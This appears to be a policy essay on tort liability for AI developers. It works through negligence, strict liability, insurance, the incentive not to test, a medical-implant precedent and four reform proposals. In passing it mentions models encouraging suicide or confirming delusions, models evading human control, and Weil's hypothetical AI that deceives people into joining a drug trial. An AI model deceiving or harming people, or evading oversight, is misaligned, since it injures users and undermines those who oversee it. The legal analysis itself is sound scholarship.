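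Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million harm, which is an expected loss of $1 million. A test that would reveal the problem costs $0.3 million. Fixing the problem costs another $0.4 million and cuts the chance of harm to 0.5%. Together, the test and fix cost $0.7 million and reduce the expected loss by $0.75 million (1.5% of $50 million), so a reasonable developer pays for both, though the margin is narrow. Including the expected harm that remains, the total cost to everyone is $0.95 million with the test and fix and $1 million without them.

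B also includes any benefits lost because the fix makes the model less useful, and developers will say those benefits are enormous. Krook warns against accepting that claim from companies that also say they cannot predict harm.

### Four rulings

The developer's cheapest choice depends on the ruling. The figures below assume that every victim sues, that courts make no mistakes and that lawyers cost nothing.

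| Ruling | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of testing and fixing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only failures the developer knew about count | $0 | $0.7 million | Do nothing |
| Foreseeable categories of harm count, and testing is part of reasonable care | $1 million | $0.7 million | Test and fix |
| A user's wrongdoing always excuses the developer | $0 | $0.7 million | Do nothing |
| Strict liability | $1 million | $0.95 million | Test and fix |

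If courts hold developers liable only for failures they knew about, a developer does best by not looking for any. If courts treat testing as part of reasonable care, a developer that skips the test is liable even for failures it didn't know about, and it expects to pay $1 million. It pays for every harm because the fix would have prevented three out of four, so each victim can show that the developer's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. A developer that tests and fixes its model owes nothing for the harms that still happen, because it took reasonable care.

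The table assumes that every harm involves a wrongdoer, but excusing the developer for users' wrongdoing can lead it to skip testing even if most harms are accidents. Suppose wrongdoers cause 40% of the expected loss, and innocent customers who follow bad advice cause the rest. Doing nothing then costs the developer $0.6 million, which is still less than $0.7 million. The innocent customers also lose the protection of the test, even though the excuse doesn't apply to their cases. In this example, any rule that removes more than 30% of the expected damages makes it cheaper to do nothing.

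Under strict liability the developer also pays for the remaining harm, so testing and fixing saves it only $50,000. But strict liability gives it a reason to go beyond accepted practice. Suppose an experimental alignment technique costs $100,000 and would cut the remaining chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.2%, reducing expected harm by $150,000. The developer would pay for the technique under strict liability, but it would have little reason to do so under negligence, because it already owes nothing and a court would probably not fault it for passing over a technique that few others use.

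One of the main arguments for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) is that it would give companies a financial reason to look for new safety methods. These are needed because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. Choi adds that strict liability works this way only if developers can find cost-effective ways to avoid harm. Otherwise it is only a penalty for releasing the model, which may still appeal to people who think AI is not ready for release.

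An accident can cost a developer business as well as damages. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear the bad publicity from a lawsuit more than the money they might lose in it. If customers leave whether or not the developer was careful, the lost business gives it the same incentive as strict liability. A developer that expected to lose $60 million in business after an accident would test and fix its model under any of the four rulings.

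### Developers that cannot pay

Now suppose the developer can pay only $20 million, which makes it what economists call "judgment-proof." With an untested model, it expects to pay at most $0.4 million (2% of $20 million), even if a court holds it liable for the full $50 million. Testing and fixing still costs at least $0.7 million, so the developer does nothing under all four rulings. If the harm happens, at least $30 million of the victims' losses will go uncompensated.

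The two rulings that made a rich developer test its model do not lose their effect at the same point:

| The developer can pay | Negligence: do nothing | Negligence: test and fix | Strict liability: do nothing | Strict liability: test and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $0.7 million | $1 million | $0.95 million |
| $40 million | $0.8 million | $0.7 million | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
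| $20 million | $0.4 million | $0.7 million | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |

A developer with $40 million tests its model under negligence but not under strict liability, because taking care removes the whole threat of damages under negligence but still leaves a 0.5% chance of losing everything under strict liability. Ramakrishnan regards this as an important advantage of negligence. A company's top lawyer can tell its executives that following the best safety practices offers some protection from ruin, which the lawyer could not say under strict liability.

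Negligence does not solve the problem for the largest harms. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. It can cut the chance to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million, or to 0.1% for $200 million. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the more expensive options.

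The arithmetic supports this only for the $50 million option. The $200 million option costs another $150 million but reduces expected damage by a further $800 million, so reasonable care requires it. But the developer can never expect to lose more than $100 million (2% of $5 billion), so the threat of damages alone will not persuade it to spend $200 million. It might spend $50 million if it thought juries would accept that as reasonable.

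Ramakrishnan worries that a developer facing ruinous liability for one accident would take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it would have little left to lose.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the law must require cover, because a company has no reason to insure against damages it will never have to pay. The paper cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental liability. Under strict liability with a required $50 million policy, a fair premium would be $1 million for the untested model and $0.25 million for the fixed one, so the developer with $20 million would have the same reason to test as a rich one. This works only if the insurer checks that the model has been tested and fixed. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the developer saves $0.7 million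 by skipping the test and fix.

### The incentive not to test

If developers are liable only for failures they knew about, testing costs them more than the price of the test. A developer owes nothing before the test, but once the test reveals a failure, it must choose between a $0.4 million fix and an expected $1 million in damages, perhaps with punitive damages as well.

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, examined whether liability rules give people enough reason to learn about the dangers they create. According to the summary of his results in Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, strict liability leads people to seek the socially best amount of information, at least if they are indifferent to risk and uninsured. Under negligence, the result depends on how courts define carelessness.

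Suppose the test in the worked example costs $0.5 million instead of $0.3 million. The test and fix together now cost $0.9 million and prevent only $0.75 million in harm, so society is better off without them. A court that considered the whole decision would excuse a developer that skipped the test. But a court that asked only whether the developer had made the $0.4 million fix would find it careless, since the fix alone costs less than the harm it prevents. Under the second approach, the developer would spend $0.9 million to avoid $1 million in damages. Kaplow and Shavell described this excess in another 1992 paper. They explained that information can be worth more to a person than to society because whoever meets the standard of care escapes all liability. A ruling that counts only known failures has the opposite effect and leads to too little testing.

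Insurance can also discourage testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that a company that has not investigated its product can buy insurance at a price based on average danger, but may discover that it must pay much more if it investigates. They find that a company may therefore prefer not to know, even if the information is free.

Ramakrishnan argues that liability also discourages companies from analyzing and disclosing risks they have already found. A careful record helps a company prove that it took reasonable care, but it also helps victims prove that the product hurt them and that the company knew it might. Regulators can require testing and disclosure from car and chemical companies, but AI developers face much weaker rules. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling because the public relies on AI developers to investigate dangers that nobody yet understands well, such as models that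 evade human control.

Strict liability would not remove the problem, because proof that a company knew of a danger would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan adds that companies would have even more to fear from evidence that their product caused an injury, since that would be enough to make them pay.

In cybersecurity, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies and their insurers sometimes prefer to hire lawyers rather than safety engineers, and bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. AI developers have not gone that far, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish failure rates and accounts of serious incidents. But outsiders cannot tell which questions the companies decided not to investigate.

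### A duty to test and required outside tests

Courts can weaken developers' incentive to stay ignorant of risks by relying on constructive knowledge and treating testing as part of reasonable care, as *Borel* did for asbestos. Mukherjee and Chang apply similar reasoning to information that a company already has. They cite the rule that tugboat operators had to listen for weather warnings once radios were available, whatever the industry custom. In their view, a developer likewise has a duty to act on its safety logs and risk assessments.

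A duty to test is hard to enforce because the victim must show what a test that nobody ran would have found. If only half the victims in the worked example could show this, doing nothing would cost the developer $0.5 million, and the developer would skip the test. Doubling the damages would bring the cost back to $1 million. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or that did not employ independent evaluators.

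These extra damages would apply only if a victim won, so they would be useless if courts ruled that only known failures count as foreseeable. They would also do little to deter a company that could not pay ordinary damages. For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan therefore suggests making officers and directors personally liable if the company had not employed independent evaluators.

Required outside testing takes effect before anyone is hurt. Suppose the law makes the developer pay for the $0.3 million test. Once the developer knows about the failure, it will make the $0.4 million fix to avoid $1 million in expected damages, even if courts treat only known failures as foreseeable. The developer with $20 million would gain nothing by making the fix, because its expected damages are also $0.4 million, so a regulator would have to order it.

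Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and must give independent parties the power to check that they do. Independence may be hard to achieve, because outside evaluators depend on the companies for access to their models, and several employees of METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, used to work at leading AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes legal protection for good-faith testers who disclose their findings responsibly, including against account suspension.

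California and New York require leading developers to disclose their protocols for preventing catastrophic misuse. California also requires them to report critical safety incidents but, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes, creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

### What liability did to medical devices

Companies might respond to liability by abandoning useful products instead of making them safer. The clearest evidence comes from medical implants. In the 1980s large chemical companies such as DuPont sold polymers to implant makers, although these sales were a tiny part of their business. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed a similar course. In response, suppliers withdrew from the whole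 implant market.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patent applications for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. The comparison excluded jaw and breast implants, so the fall is unlikely to reflect the failures of those products. Implant patenting also fell at American firms relative to foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers.

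The chemical companies' own polymer patenting did not fall. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. This estimate does not subtract any benefit from fewer dangerous products. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

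Earlier research found the opposite relationship. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent proportionately more on research. Galasso and Luo (2017) found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, perhaps because doctors had less use for devices that prevent injuries. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), they found that leading device firms introduced fewer new products in categories that attracted lawsuits. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms' patenting did not slow.

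Liability does not always discourage innovation, but it can when a large supplier sells to many small companies in risky fields. Galasso and Luo expect the same problem in artificial intelligence, where new companies often depend on large suppliers and may go bankrupt if sued. A developer might, for example, stop selling access to its model to small medical firms, or pass the cost of liability on to its customers. In a mathematical model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the developer liable pushes safety spending up directly but also leaves less profit to fund it. Under one set of assumptions, the developer charges the businesses that use its model higher fees, and safety spending stays the same.

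The 1998 exemption is an imperfect precedent for AI developers because a developer's training largely determines how a chatbot built on its model will answer, while a polymer supplier does not decide how an implant behaves. The exemption also would not have covered a company that runs its own chatbot, because that company designs the finished product. None of these studies measured spending on safety, so they cannot show how much alignment work a given ruling would produce.

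### Four proposals

Abungu, Ramakrishnan, Rane and Weil each propose a different way to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

| Proposal | What the injured person must still prove | What the developer gains from safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Abungu's categorical duty | Breach, causation and a foreseeable harm | A full defense if the jury thinks it was careful |
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine | That the model malfunctioned and that the developer's carelessness caused the injury | Evidence to overcome the inference that it was careless |
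| Rane's presumptions | Injury and causation, with breach and foreseeability easier to establish | The means to rebut the presumptions |
| Weil's strict liability | Injury and causation, plus the risk of catastrophe if seeking punitive damages | Fewer injuries to pay for and smaller punitive damages |

#### Abungu

Abungu's proposal would change only the judge's decision about duty, and only for personal injuries caused by autonomous agents. Nothing would change in states that presume a duty, such as Oregon. In states that follow the Third Restatement, judges could deny a duty only for extraordinary reasons, such as national security. In states such as New York, judges now look closely at the facts of each case. Under the proposal, they would instead accept that autonomous agents as a class may injure people. A developer that can now expect a judge to dismiss the claim would have to persuade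 a jury that it had been careful.

Abungu's proposal to take foreseeability out of duty must answer an objection that the law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raised in 2008. They argued that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make people more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability under breach and proximate cause. That answers the objection, since a developer that could not have known of the danger would still win.

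The cost of suits that careful developers eventually win is a bigger problem. If defending a claim costs $5 million, the expected cost to the careful developer in the worked example is only $25,000 (0.5% of $5 million). But a company facing thousands of small claims could spend far more, and might withdraw useful features to avoid being sued.

#### Ramakrishnan

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine addresses the next obstacle, proving carelessness. Many states already let juries infer from an obvious malfunction that a product was defective. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness if, for example, a model encouraged a user to commit suicide or confirmed a psychotic user's delusions. The plaintiff could then reach a jury without an expert witness. Experts can be hard to find because many have worked for AI companies and may still own shares in them. A judge could go further and require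 the developer to prove it was careful.

Victims would still have to show that the carelessness caused the injury, which Weil thinks will be hard with such opaque systems. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it.

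One objection is that victims who can win without investigating the company will uncover less about its conduct. Ramakrishnan answers that evidence of serious wrongdoing increases damages, so lawyers will keep looking for it, as they have in the suits over ChatGPT. A more serious limitation is that the doctrine doesn't help much when a model does what a malicious user wants. For example, a model that finds flaws in code for a hacker has not obviously malfunctioned. The neighbor's case is easier because the man asked only for a bad smell.

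#### Rane

Rane's presumptions, that AI is less predictable than people and unsuited to decisions that could seriously hurt someone, most directly reverse the incentive not to test. A developer could rebut them with independent tests of the model in its actual uses, or by publishing a full analysis of the model's behavior. It would have to make the data and code available for checking, though only to trusted outsiders if the material contained trade secrets, so tests it kept secret would not help it in court. It would also need a review before anyone used the model for a new purpose.

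The published tests could still hurt the developer, since a report that rebuts the general presumption might also reveal the particular danger that injured the victim. In extraordinary or low-risk cases, Rane would give developers that share safety information a safe harbor from liability. Open release is a larger difficulty, because a developer that publishes its model's weights does not know how people will use them and so cannot test a representative sample of uses. Under Rane's proposal, it might be unable to rebut the presumptions however careful it had been, and might stop publishing weights that independent researchers need.

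#### Weil

Weil's proposal goes furthest because it removes the need to prove carelessness. It would also charge developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

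The award depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. At 0.02%, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, and must do so before seeing how the system fails. A developer would also expect to pay only a tenth of the $2 billion if only one in ten systems that carry this risk ever causes a smaller accident. Weil acknowledges that his proposal works poorly if such smaller accidents are unlikely.

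Courts would also have to change existing rules. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to set them at many times the compensation, as Weil's figure of 200 times would require. He thinks state courts or legislatures could make these changes.

The main objection to strict liability is still over-deterrence, meaning the loss of useful products. Ramakrishnan doubts that the subsidies Weil favors would prevent it. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would limit strict liability to cases where companies can reduce and insure the risk that remains after they have taken care. This would exclude AI financial advisers, for example, because no adviser can control a market crash.

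Weil argues that strict liability is needed because negligence law cannot fault a company for releasing a model whose dangers nobody knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. By that reasoning, a jury could find that releasing a model was careless even if no further precaution was available. Negligence law would then cover some of the decisions Weil wants strict liability to cover.

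Strict liability could discourage developers from publishing weights even when the benefits outweigh the risks, such as when a published model helps more people defend against cyberattacks than carry them out. But Ramakrishnan points out that it could also reward publication, because publishing makes it harder for victims to prove which model an attacker used. For example, if a hosted model causes $1 million in expected harm and victims can trace 90% of it to the developer, the developer pays $0.9 million. If publishing the weights doubles the harm to $2 million but victims can trace only 40% of it, the developer pays $0.8 million. Under negligence, the developer would also have to consider that a jury might find the riskier form of release careless.

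Weil thinks a developer such as Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its published model to build a bioweapon. But if Chinese developers learned from the model, and the added competition led OpenAI to release something dangerous, he accepts that no court would hold Meta responsible. For such harms, he suggests that governments may need to regulate open release directly.
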